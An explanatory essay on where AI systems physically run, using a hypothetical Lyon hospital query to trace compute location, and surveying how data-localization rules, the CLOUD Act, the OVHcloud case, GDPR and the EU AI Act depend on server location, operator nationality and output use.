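# Where Does the AI Run? The Location of Computing as a Point of Control in AI Governance

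## What does it mean to ask where an AI runs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on physical machines. A chatbot or a program that reads X-rays is software, but chips in a particular building compute each of its answers. Those machines, with the facilities, networks and management software they need, are the system's *compute substrate*. They take up land, use power, have owners and are located in some government's territory. Governments already subsidize them and restrict their sale, and a growing number of rules depend on where they are.

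Earlier papers in the field have used the word "substrate". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls computing power the "substrate" for the information processing in AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) applies the word to chips, and defines "AI compute" as the physical computers used for AI activities. The more common word, "compute", is ambiguous because people use it both for the machines and for the amount of calculation they do.

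For most AI services people use today, the question "Where does it run?" has several answers, and they can point to different countries. Following a single request is the easiest way to see this.

### A doctor's question in Lyon

Suppose a hospital doctor in Lyon asks an AI assistant whether a new blood thinner is safe with the drugs a patient already takes. An Irish firm sells the assistant and pays to use the underlying model, which a US developer trained. A US cloud company hosts that model in Frankfurt, on chips that a US company designed and a Taiwanese company made. The case is invented, but each of these arrangements is ordinary.

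The doctor's laptop only encrypts the question and sends it to the Irish firm's application, the program that turns a general model into a medical product. The application checks the doctor's login, fetches the relevant part of the patient's record, adds the firm's standing instructions and joins everything into one text, the *prompt*. The application may run in Frankfurt, Dublin or wherever else the firm rents servers, so a server in one of these places handles the patient's data before any AI model does.

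The prompt then goes to the cloud company's endpoint in Frankfurt, the network address where it accepts requests for the model. Management software there checks the Irish firm's account, meters the request for billing and picks a machine with spare capacity, which may be outside Frankfurt.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, documents how requests are routed between sites on Bedrock, its service for renting models. AWS's *Implementing cross-region inference with Amazon Bedrock while maintaining your landing zone structure* uses the example of requests that start in Frankfurt and can travel within a group of European sites. With this kind of routing, according to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, stored data stays by default where it started, while prompts and answers may move to another site in the same broad geography. If AWS keeps copies to detect abuse, it stores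 them at the destination. Customers who allow routing anywhere in the world save about 10 percent, by AWS's own comparison. In *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, AWS tells customers with location requirements to look up every possible destination rather than rely on the geographic prefix in a routing profile's name.

Anthropic, a US developer, also gives customers separate settings for where the model runs and where data is stored. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the first setting defaults to "global". Anthropic explains that when customers use its models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the endpoint or routing profile determines where the model runs instead. So in the Lyon case, a line in the Irish firm's configuration may decide which country processes the patient's record. But if the assistant looks something up in a connected service, that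 service does the work on its own machines, which the line does not control. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* describes this limit for Anthropic's own location setting.

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called its *weights*, which the cloud company has already loaded into the memory of the chosen server's chips. Software splits the prompt into *tokens* (word fragments). The chips use the tokens and weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The US developer's staff and machines may take no part in any of this. The answer goes back through the Irish firm's application, which may check it and save a copy, and appears in Lyon a few seconds after the doctor asked.

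### Training, inference and FLOP

The computing in Frankfurt was *inference*, which means running a finished model to produce outputs. *Training*, which produced the weights, happened months earlier and quite possibly on another continent. During training, chips process an enormous body of text, repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the actual text and adjusting the weights slightly. The chips have to share their adjustments constantly, so thousands of them must work together as one machine.

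That difference determines how easily each job can move. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey by an optical network engineer, rates training as low in portability and inference as medium, since an operator can run copies of a model in many places but wants them near the users. The ratings are relative, with no measured cut-offs, but they fit the Lyon case. The developer could train the model at only a few sites in the world, while the cloud company could serve it from Frankfurt or Paris without the doctor noticing.

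The common unit for both jobs is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP per second the speed of a chip or a group of chips. A US executive order of October 2023 used both. As Sastry and colleagues describe it, developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies had to report computing clusters, each in a single data center, capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time a cluster right at the reporting line would need to train a model right at the reporting line:

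10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

That assumes the chips run at their full rated speed, which they never quite do. At 40 percent of that speed, the run takes 29 days. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025 (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but the European Union's AI Act has a similar threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in about 28 hours at full speed.

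Answering the doctor's question takes far less computation than training the model. A rule of thumb for inference is two operations per weight for each token read or written. For a model with 100 billion weights, a prompt of 2,000 tokens and an answer of 500 would take 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. It would take 200 billion such questions to match one training run of 10²⁶ operations, but a billion people asking one question a day would get there in under seven months. Inference can therefore occupy most of the world's AI machines even though each answer takes little computation. Sastry and colleagues collected estimates from around 2021, before the chatbot boom, in which AWS put inference at 90 percent of its workload and Google put it at 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning. Training and inference have also become harder to separate since then, because developers now train models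 partly by having them generate vast numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, so a modern training run includes a lot of inference.

### From the chip to the cloud region

The smallest part of the substrate is the *AI chip*, a processor built for this arithmetic. Its speed matters, as do its memory capacity and how fast it can move data between memory and processor and exchange data with nearby chips. Engineers typically mount several chips in one *server*. An eight-chip system from Nvidia, the leading designer, draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the figure Sastry and colleagues use.

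Many servers on a fast network make a *cluster*. AWS announced one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would fill 2,500 such servers and draw over 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A cluster may therefore have no single location, although most operators keep theirs together because distance slows communication.

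A *data center* is the building, with its power supply and cooling. Cruzes puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack (the cabinet that holds servers), which three of those Nvidia systems would reach. Racks that draw more power need liquid cooling. Large AI sites now draw tens to hundreds of megawatts.

Cloud customers choose a *cloud region*, which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins describe in *Compute North vs. Compute South* as a group of interconnected data centers in one area, named after a nearby city. "Frankfurt", for example, refers to several buildings in or around Frankfurt. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 regions run by the six largest providers, 101 of which offered AI chips. A later count by Oxford researchers, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, included European providers such as OVHcloud and came to 225 regions, 132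 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries.

The *management software*, which engineers call the control plane, starts, moves, watches and stops workloads (computing jobs) on all this hardware. It belongs in a definition of physical machines because a server is useless if nobody can log in to it or send it a job. In *Sovereign 2.0*, Stark and Wilkie (2026) extend the boundary of a cloud service to administrators' logins, logging systems, key storage and the channels through which a supplier's staff give remote support. Any of these may be in a different country from the servers.

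The weights, the patient's record and the Irish firm's application are not part of the substrate, because they are information and can be copied. The US developer can have the same weights in Frankfurt, Virginia and Tokyo at once, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. A chip, however, is in one place and can do only a limited amount of arithmetic each second. It may work on many people's requests at once, but no one else can use the capacity that the doctor's request is taking up at that moment.

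A phone can count as a compute substrate, because the definition depends on what a machine is doing. If the assistant had an offline mode that ran a small model on the doctor's phone, the phone would be the compute substrate for the answers it gave offline. Whether phones should be regulated is a separate question. Sastry and colleagues reserve the term "AI chips" for high-end data center hardware, and they do not expect phone chips to suit the most powerful models.

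### Five meanings of "where"

People who ask where an AI runs may want to know any of five things.

| Meaning of "where" | What the person wants to know | Answer for the doctor's request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical position | Which building holds the chip? | A data center in or near Frankfurt, or in another European region if the cloud company reroutes the request |
| Legal territory | On whose soil does the machine stand? | Germany, and so the European Union |
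| Nationality of the operator | In which country does the company that runs the machine have its headquarters? | The United States |
| Place in the network | Is it a provider's data center (*cloud*), the customer's own building (*on-premises*) or a device at the point of use (*edge*)? | The cloud |
| Keys and management software | Who can unlock the data, and who can start, move or stop the workload? | Mostly the US cloud company; the Irish firm may hold the keys to its stored data |

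A server's physical location affects its exposure to heat waves, power cuts and war, and neither contracts nor encryption can keep a destroyed server running. Stark and Wilkie recount that in 2026 drones hit or landed near AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and that two of the company's groups of data centers in the Emirates were badly impaired.

A computer's physical location usually determines its legal territory, but legal boundaries differ from the boundaries between cities. A request that moves from Frankfurt to Paris leaves the territory of a German rule but stays within that of an EU rule. Lehdonvirta and colleagues faced the reverse problem, where one country contains more than one legal territory. They counted Hong Kong separately from mainland China, in part because its legal system is partly separate.

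The operator's nationality brings in a second government. States claim authority over their own companies abroad as well as over what happens on their soil, so the United States and Germany may both have a claim on the machine in Frankfurt. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) classifies 775 data center projects, counting as operators the companies that ran a site's operations or provided cloud services from it, but not those that had only lent money or sold hardware. By this definition, one building can have two operators, a landlord that runs the site and a cloud company that rents space in it. The paper also distinguishes a legal claim from control. Whether a government can get at the data or restrict the computing depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

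An AI's place in the network can change while its software stays the same. Suppose the hospital buys a server, puts it in its own basement and runs an open-weight model on it (one whose weights anyone can download). The AI now runs on-premises, and its position, territory and operator are all French. If the hospital then hires a foreign supplier to manage the server remotely with full administrator rights, the first four answers stay roughly the same, but the fifth is foreign again.

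Stark and Wilkie, who also work for the consultancy Accenture, think the fifth meaning is the most neglected. A service can satisfy every rule about keeping data in the country and still depend on foreigners for logins, logs or recovery after a failure. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing, decide and act. Both sides of such debates tend to overlook that encrypted data ordinarily has to be decrypted for inference. The Irish firm can encrypt the patient's record in storage and keep the key to itself, but a chip can't ordinarily compute on text it can't read. *Confidential computing* is meant to close that gap with hardware protection that hides data from the machine's operator while the data is in use.

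Buyers have begun to score these things separately. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), a scheme for judging companies that want to sell cloud services to EU bodies, has eight objectives. Keeping storage and processing in Europe and giving customers control of encryption keys are two of the four factors under the data and AI objective, which makes up 10 percent of the score. Exposure to foreign law has its own objective, as does the ability of Europeans to run the service without foreign help. The supply chain, including where the hardware was made, has the largest weight, at 20 percent. These percentages slightly understate the role of location, because a bidder must also reach a minimum level on every objective, whatever it scores on the others. The Commission used the framework to award a €180 million contract to four providers in April 2026, according to its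 *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026).

The table leaves out the origin of the chips, which the Commission weights heavily, because it doesn't determine where an AI runs. Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide the supply chain into four stages: designing chips, fabricating them, installing them to provide compute, and using that compute. Where an AI runs is a matter of the third stage. A chip's American design and Taiwanese manufacture belong to the first two, and they stay the same wherever the chip ends up. They can still matter a great deal to a government that wants to control the chip's sale or worries about spare parts.

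### The layers at which AI can be governed

Control over machines is only one way to control an AI system. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) distinguishes four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Its "deployment" covers the use of AI in real settings and the resulting outputs and effects. This section separates deployment, in a narrower sense, from use, because different people control them in the Lyon example. The Irish firm controls deployment by deciding who hosts the assistant, who gets a login and what is logged. The doctor controls use by deciding what to ask and whether to act on the answer.

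A government can regulate a different party at each layer. A rule about data could bar the Irish firm from putting patients' names in prompts. A rule about compute could require the cloud company to report very large jobs. A rule about models could require the US developer to test for dangerous medical advice before release. A rule about deployment could require the assistant to run inside the EU, and a rule about use could require the doctor to check any dose against an approved reference.

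Location matters to some of these rules but not to others. Where the servers are affects which authorities can inspect them and whether a foreign government can demand the logs. It doesn't affect whether the model's advice is right. A model that recommends the wrong dose of a blood thinner when hosted in Frankfurt would make the same mistake in Virginia. A hospital that insists on European hosting therefore gives its patients' records some protection, but doesn't make the dosing advice more accurate.

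Reuel and colleagues pair each of their targets with six things a regulator or outside party might want to do, including assessing a system, getting access to it, verifying claims about it and securing it. For compute, the verification problems are checking where a chip is and what job it is running. For deployment, they include producing audit results that outsiders can trust. The catalog lists unsolved problems, and the paper describes many of the tools in it as hypothetical.

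### Why compute attracts regulators

The case for governing AI through computing hardware comes mostly from Sastry and colleagues (2024). They rate hardware high on four properties and the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and human talent) lower on all four. Trained models, which are the output, match hardware only on concentration.

Computing hardware is *detectable*. A large AI cluster has tens of thousands of chips, uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of US households, and sits in a building the size of several football fields that needed permits. The paper acknowledges that an operator could hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding a data center does not reveal which models it hosts.

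Computing power is *excludable*. To use a chip, a person must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever has the chip can refuse, if necessary by unplugging it. Access to published information can't be cut off this way. As an example, Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Hardware is also *quantifiable*. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, but nobody has a good way to measure the talent of a research team. The hardware supply chain is also *concentrated*. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center GPUs, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

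Sastry and colleagues derive three uses from these properties. *Visibility* means knowing who is developing and running advanced AI, for instance through a registry of chips or reports from cloud companies on their largest customers. *Allocation* means influencing who gets to build what, as when a government pays for university researchers' computing time. *Enforcement* means being able to respond when someone breaks a rule. Ideas for enforcement range from cutting off a customer to hardware that limits how many chips can be joined together, or that lets a risky training run start only if several parties agree. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable, and they warn that such measures could damage privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate too much power in a few hands. The first safeguard they suggest is to exclude small-scale computing.

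In the Lyon case, all three uses depend on the cloud company. Its billing records show how much computing the Irish firm buys, its stock of chips in Frankfurt limits what anyone in the region can run, and it can close the firm's account.

Ansari, reviewing the field two years later, bases the case on detectability, excludability and quantifiability, and treats concentration as something that may be temporary. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop the hardware controls that treaties would need most, such as meters built into chips, and that these controls would take about four more years to spread widely enough. By then, more companies may be able to make advanced chips.

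Sastry and colleagues' original argument was mainly about large training runs. It is less certain that the four properties hold for AI already in use, because a single copy of a finished model needs relatively little hardware, and they concede that finding the computers it runs on would be extremely difficult.

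## Which laws depend on where the AI runs?

The doctor's request in Lyon can fall under the laws of several countries at once, but only some of those laws depend on where the server is. Others depend on which company runs the server or where the people using the AI's answers are. If the server moves abroad, the laws tied to its old location no longer apply to it, but the others usually still do.

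### Claiming authority and enforcing it

International law recognizes several grounds on which a state may claim authority, or *jurisdiction*. According to Richardson and colleagues, the *territorial principle* covers conduct on a state's soil and conduct elsewhere that has substantial *effects* there. The *nationality principle* lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Germany's claim on the Frankfurt server rests on territory, and the American claim rests on nationality. France can base a claim on effects, since a wrong answer would harm a patient in Lyon.

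These grounds justify making a rule, but enforcing it is harder because a state's police can't act in another country without that country's consent. In September 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, €30.5 million under EU privacy law. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the fine unenforceable. It couldn't have made that argument if it had offices and bank accounts in the Netherlands.

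A state that can't reach the company can ask the other government for help, normally under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist describes the steps in a March 2026 post. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) sends a request to Canada's Department of Justice, which passes it to its foreign counterpart. The counterpart then gets an order from a local court and serves it on the company. Geist (2026) says this takes months, which is often too slow for investigations of terrorism or child exploitation. Much of the law described below exists because governments wanted a faster process.

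### Rules attached to the machine

Search and seizure depends on the first two meanings of "where", the building and the territory it stands in. A German court can authorize police to enter the Frankfurt data center and take the server, but a French court can't, even though the patient and the doctor are in France. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer's post on privacylawyer.ca, contrasts the search warrant with the *production order*. A warrant lets police search a place, so the court needs authority over that place. A production order requires a person to hand over records, which can be anywhere as long as the court has authority over the person.

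Building and power rules are even more local. As passed in 2023, Germany's Energy Efficiency Act requires data centers that open from July 2026 to limit the power they use for cooling and other overhead to about 20 percent of what their computers use. In March 2025, Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, stopped allowing new data centers automatically in any zone and began deciding case by case. In August 2025, the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Such rules determine where new data centers can be built, and therefore where future AI can run, but they have little effect on requests sent to existing ones.

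*Data localization* laws require companies to keep certain data in a particular territory. In 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to keep their payment data "stored in a system only in India". The order governs storage, and the bank later explained that companies may process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copies and bring the data back to India within a day. A payment company could therefore run a fraud-detection model on foreign chips and comply, as long as it met those conditions.

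A French rule of this type applies in Lyon. Companies that host patients' records for French hospitals need a special certification, and since May 2026 every certified host has had to store the records within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Storing them in Frankfurt meets this requirement. A host must also tell its customers if a law from outside Europe could force it to give access, because storing records in Europe doesn't keep every foreign government from getting them.

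### Rules attached to the company: Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, a US magistrate judge issued a warrant for the emails in a Microsoft account in a drug investigation. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin because it assigned accounts to data centers by the country users entered when they signed up, which it didn't verify. It handed over the account records it kept in the United States but not the emails, even though its staff could have retrieved them without leaving the country.

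The dispute was therefore about where the search would happen. Microsoft said it would happen in Dublin, where the emails were, while the government said it would happen in the United States, where Microsoft would disclose them. In July 2016 a federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft. It reasoned that the statute protected users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would occur where Microsoft fetched the emails. The US Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* then asked the Supreme Court whether a provider must disclose emails in its control "even if the provider has decided to store" them abroad. Ireland told the Court that it would consider a treaty request quickly.

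Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled on the question. The act added section 2713 to Title 18 of the United States Code. That section requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is "located within or outside of the United States". The Court then dismissed the case as moot, and the section remains in force.

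Section 2713 of the CLOUD Act applies to any provider that US courts have authority over, regardless of nationality, which can include a French company with a business in the United States. The US Department of Justice says the Act didn't change which providers those are and only restored the practice from before 2016. The department adds that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already requires its members to be able to compel providers in their territory to disclose data they control, wherever it is stored. In a joint assessment, the EU's data protection board and its data protection supervisor objected that Congress had written into law a practice likely to bypass the legal assistance treaty between the EU and the United States (EDPB and EDPS, 2019). Both accounts can be right, since the older practice also bypassed the treaty.

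Under the CLOUD Act, a US court could order the American cloud company to produce records of the Lyon request from Frankfurt. The company would have to produce only what it has. If it kept no copy of the prompt, it would have none to hand over, and if the Irish firm held the keys to the stored records, the company could produce only encrypted ones. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, a briefing for Swiss authorities, says that the Act gives US officials no direct access to data abroad and that they need a court order, reasonable suspicion and a specific criminal investigation. The provision covers only disclosure, so it doesn't let a US court use the Frankfurt chips or stop the model.

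A company that gets such an order may face a conflict with EU law. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data can be recognized only if it is based on an international agreement. Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice releases white paper on CLOUD Act* describes the second part of the CLOUD Act as a framework for agreements with other governments on cross-border requests. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. Where one exists, a provider may ask the US court to cancel an order that would make it break the other country's law. Without one, as with data from France or Germany, the provider would have to rely on *comity*, the general respect that courts owe to foreign law.

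How often US authorities obtain data stored abroad is less clear than what the law allows. *Number of CLOUD Act requests* (Jongen, Ramos and van Wengen, 2022), a memo that lawyers wrote for the Dutch government, collects statements from large US providers. Amazon had said since July 2020 that it had given US law enforcement no business or government content stored outside the United States. Microsoft said in November 2021 that it had never given any government access to personal data of EU public bodies. These are the companies' own statements, and they are at least four years old. According to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, a legal opinion that University of Cologne scholars wrote for Germany's interior ministry concludes that US authorities have extensive legal power to reach data stored in Europe. A hospital choosing a supplier has to consider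 both the extent of this power and how rarely companies say authorities have used it to obtain data like the hospital's.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires "any organization or citizen" to support state intelligence work. It doesn't mention data abroad, but Richardson and colleagues count China and the United States among the countries that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Both laws are in force. No Chinese company takes part in the Lyon request, but if the Irish firm rented chips from Alibaba in Frankfurt instead, China would have a nationality claim on the host and Germany's territorial claim would stay the same.

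### OVHcloud between Canada and France

A dispute over the French provider OVHcloud shows what happens when neither state gives way. It involves records from ordinary servers, but a log of prompts to an AI model would raise the same problem. On April 19, 2024, an Ontario court issued a production order for data linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The RCMP wanted subscriber details and metadata, but not the content of communications.

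France's 1968 *blocking statute*, strengthened in 2022, forbids French companies from giving economically sensitive information to foreign authorities outside official channels. The penalty is up to six months in prison and €90,000 per violation, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. The French economy ministry wrote twice that direct disclosure would be illegal, and the justice ministry promised to speed up a treaty request. OVHcloud had already preserved the data.

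In September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both the Canadian subsidiary and its French parent. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, because the group ran data centers there and its website presented the group as one global business. She also found that the subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had once supplied details about an address hosted in Germany. In her view the blocking statute applied, but France rarely enforced it, and police could choose between the treaty and a domestic order.

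The privacylawyer.ca post disputes each step. The "virtual presence" doctrine comes from a 2018 case in which the website Craigslist had already promised to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud's parent company rejected Canada's jurisdiction. A subsidiary can cooperate by passing a request to its parent without controlling the parent's records. And a law still applies even if prosecutors seldom use it. The argument about control is the most damaging because, according to court documents obtained by heise online, the Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data. In the Microsoft case, by contrast, staff inside the United States could fetch the emails themselves. If belonging to a corporate group amounts to control, a cloud company that opens an office in a country exposes records in all its data centers to that country's courts.

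Canadian lawyers disagree about how far a production order reaches. Geist wrote in March 2026, after the ruling, that such orders have no force outside Canada, and that Google has no legal duty to obey one because it is based in California. The law firm Osler says in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* that Canadian courts have already compelled foreign companies with a virtual presence to produce data stored abroad.

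OVHcloud asked a higher Ontario court to review the ruling. On July 31, 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstructing justice. It intends to contest the charges. The company promises customers that their data will fall under the laws of the place where it is stored, and says France would process a treaty request within weeks. Canada still has leverage over OVHcloud because the company has a subsidiary and two data centers there.

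### Rules attached to users and outputs

The EU's two main laws for AI services depend little on where the machines are. Article 3(1) of GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers processing by an organization established in the EU "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not", so it covers the Lyon hospital and the Irish firm. Article 3(2) extends the law to organizations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behavior there. The Dutch authority applied this provision to Clearview. The patient's citizenship is irrelevant under either provision, so an American tourist in the Lyon hospital gets the same protection.

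The EU AI Act goes further and can apply because of where a system's output is used. Article 2 covers *providers*, the companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also covers *deployers*, organizations that use AI systems in their work, if they are in the EU. Providers and deployers in other countries are covered "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Article 2 has applied since February 2025, but the Act's duties start at different times. Those on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Those on high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

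In the Lyon case, the Irish firm is the provider of the assistant, the hospital is the deployer and the US developer is the provider of the underlying model. The cloud company probably has no duties under the Act just for renting out machines. The output clause matters when the whole system is abroad. Suppose the hospital sends X-rays to a company in Virginia, which analyzes them with an AI system there and emails back reports. Nobody has placed that system on the EU market, and no deployer in the EU operates it, but a doctor in Lyon uses its output. The Act's preamble gives a similar example and explains that the clause is meant to stop companies from avoiding the law by outsourcing.

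The clause's scope is unclear. The preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, while Article 2 requires only that the output *is* used there. If a Virginia company wrote a report for a clinic in Boston and a patient later took it to Lyon, the article's wording would cover the company and the preamble's would not. A strict reading of Article 2 would give the EU a claim on almost any AI service in the world, with no practical way to enforce most of it.

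European evidence law is moving in the same direction. Since August 18, 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to serve binding orders directly on a provider in another to produce or preserve data (Judge-Raza, *EU e-Evidence*, 2026). The rules cover providers that offer services in the Union, and Osler notes that an order applies regardless of where the data is. A French prosecutor investigating a patient's death could therefore write to the cloud company's European office without going through the German authorities. Many such orders will go to Ireland, where large technology companies store and process much of their data, according to The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026).

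### Moving the server from Frankfurt to Virginia

Now suppose the Irish firm changes its configuration so that the model runs in Virginia, and the cloud company stores the records there too. The doctor, the companies and the model stay the same.

| Rule | Server in Frankfurt | Server in Virginia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search and seizure of the machine | German courts | US courts |
| Building and power permits | Germany and the city | Virginia and the county |
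| French rule on storing health records | Met | Broken |
| GDPR | Applies | Still applies, and its rules on transfers abroad apply too |
| EU AI Act | Applies | No change |
| EU evidence orders | Reach the cloud company | No change |
| CLOUD Act | Reaches the cloud company's records | No change in the legal duty, but the data is now on US soil |
| Chinese access laws | No Chinese company to compel | No change |

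The French rule on health records forbids the storage, but GDPR allows the data to leave the EU if the transfer meets one of its conditions. The simplest condition to meet relies on an EU decision of July 2023 that US companies protect data adequately if they join a certification program. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

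German authorities have disagreed about whether the Frankfurt arrangement was already a transfer. In 2021, an administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled against a university website whose cookie tool depended on a US provider. According to IAPP's *New EU data blockage*, the court assumed that a transfer takes place even if the data never leaves the EU, as long as the recipient may be subject to foreign requests. On that view, moving the patient's record to Virginia would change little, because GDPR would have treated it as exported from the start. A higher court lifted the order on procedural grounds in early 2022. According to the law firm SMP, Germany's data protection authorities have since taken the opposite position, that purely hypothetical access isn't a transfer. If they are right, the server's location still matters legally under GDPR, even with an American operator.

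Moving the server from Frankfurt to Virginia has a larger effect on enforcement. When the server is in Frankfurt, US investigators need the cloud company to fetch the data, and the company can object that European law forbids it. When it is in Virginia, they can also get a warrant for the machine itself. EU law still covers the AI service as broadly as before, but German police can no longer get a warrant for the machine and have to work through the company's European offices or ask Washington for help.

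### Residency, localization and sovereignty

Sellers of cloud services often use *data residency* and *data localization* as if they meant the same thing. Data residency refers to where data is stored, which is usually a region the customer chose. Data localization is a legal duty to store data in a particular place. The Irish firm has data residency in Germany because of a setting it can change at any time, but it can't change the French rule on health records, which is a localization rule.

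*Sovereignty* is about who is in charge, but its meaning varies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) borrows four senses of the term from the political scientist Stephen Krasner. A state may want to regulate what crosses its borders, exercise effective control at home, keep outsiders out of its decisions, or be recognized by other states as an equal. Localization mainly helps a state regulate what crosses its borders. It does much less to keep outsiders out of the state's decisions if a foreign company runs the machines, a problem that Richardson and colleagues have tried to measure. The Swiss briefing uses a more modest definition, under which public authorities are sovereign if they can manage and control their use of outside services, including foreign ones.

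European rules have begun to depend on who owns a cloud provider as well as where its servers are. France's SecNumCloud certification for sensitive services caps the share that non-European investors may hold in a provider. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would create four assurance levels for cloud services. According to *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026), public bodies in security work and in parts of critical sectors such as health would have to buy services at level two or above. Providers under foreign control couldn't reach level three, even with every server in Europe, unless the Commission approved their home country. The Commission could approve only countries that have no power to make a provider break EU limits on foreign access to data and that open their own cloud markets to EU companies. An industry association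 says that no major technology-producing country would meet these conditions. Geist objects that Canada, which wants approval, would be accepting terms from the EU that it would find outrageous if the United States demanded them.

The US government is now opposing these rules. On November 23, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by December 19 (The News International, *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns*, 2026). In it, he names SecNumCloud and the proposed EU act as measures that exclude US companies. He argues that American orders come with judicial review, that many countries have similar laws, and that China's access laws offer no such safeguards. The point about similar laws is well founded, given the EU's own evidence orders and Canada's treatment of OVHcloud, but it is unlikely to reassure a buyer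 who wants no foreign court to have a claim on its data.

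## Does hosting AI at home give a country control over it?

Many governments build or attract data centers because they expect to control what runs inside them. India defends domestic data centers as a national interest, and the European Commission has called them essential for European sovereignty. In these policies, "at home" covers the first two meanings of "where", since the building is in the country and the machine is therefore on its legal territory. The country may still not control the operator, the keys or the management software.

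Suppose France required hospitals to run their AI assistants on French soil. The argument that this would put France in control has four premises:

1. France has data centers with enough AI chips to run the assistants.
2. French courts and regulators can give orders to whoever runs those data centers.
3. No foreign government can get at the data or shut the assistants down.
4. The machines will keep working in a war or a diplomatic crisis, when France might lose access to machines abroad.

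The second premise is the strongest, because a state's police and courts have the most power within its territory. The others are weaker, and for many countries even the first is false.

### Which countries have the chips

Lehdonvirta and colleagues used their 2023 census of cloud regions to sort countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries had chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries had older chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Desert" countries had no AI chips in any public cloud. Most countries were in the third group. China had 27 of the 101 cloud regions with AI chips, and the United States had 22. Nvidia's H100, then the most powerful chip for training, was available in eight American regions and one Dutch region.

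The census counted regions but not the chips in each one. Providers keep those numbers secret, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would supply any. The census also left out private clusters and chips that cloud companies design for themselves.

The later Oxford count covered nine providers and listed 33 countries with AI chips. According to ITPro, 24 of those countries had hardware for training, and the other nine had only hardware for inference. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa was the only African one.

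France could easily host a hospital assistant at home. A Compute South country could too, because the assistant needs hardware only for inference. Kenya or Peru would have to build a data center or find a local provider too small to appear in the census.

### Who runs the data centers

The third premise is doubtful if the operator must answer to a foreign government. Richardson and colleagues estimated how often this happens outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They then checked the sources by hand and searched further where Perplexity found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Few sources gave the number of chips, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

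| Operator | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company in any other country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
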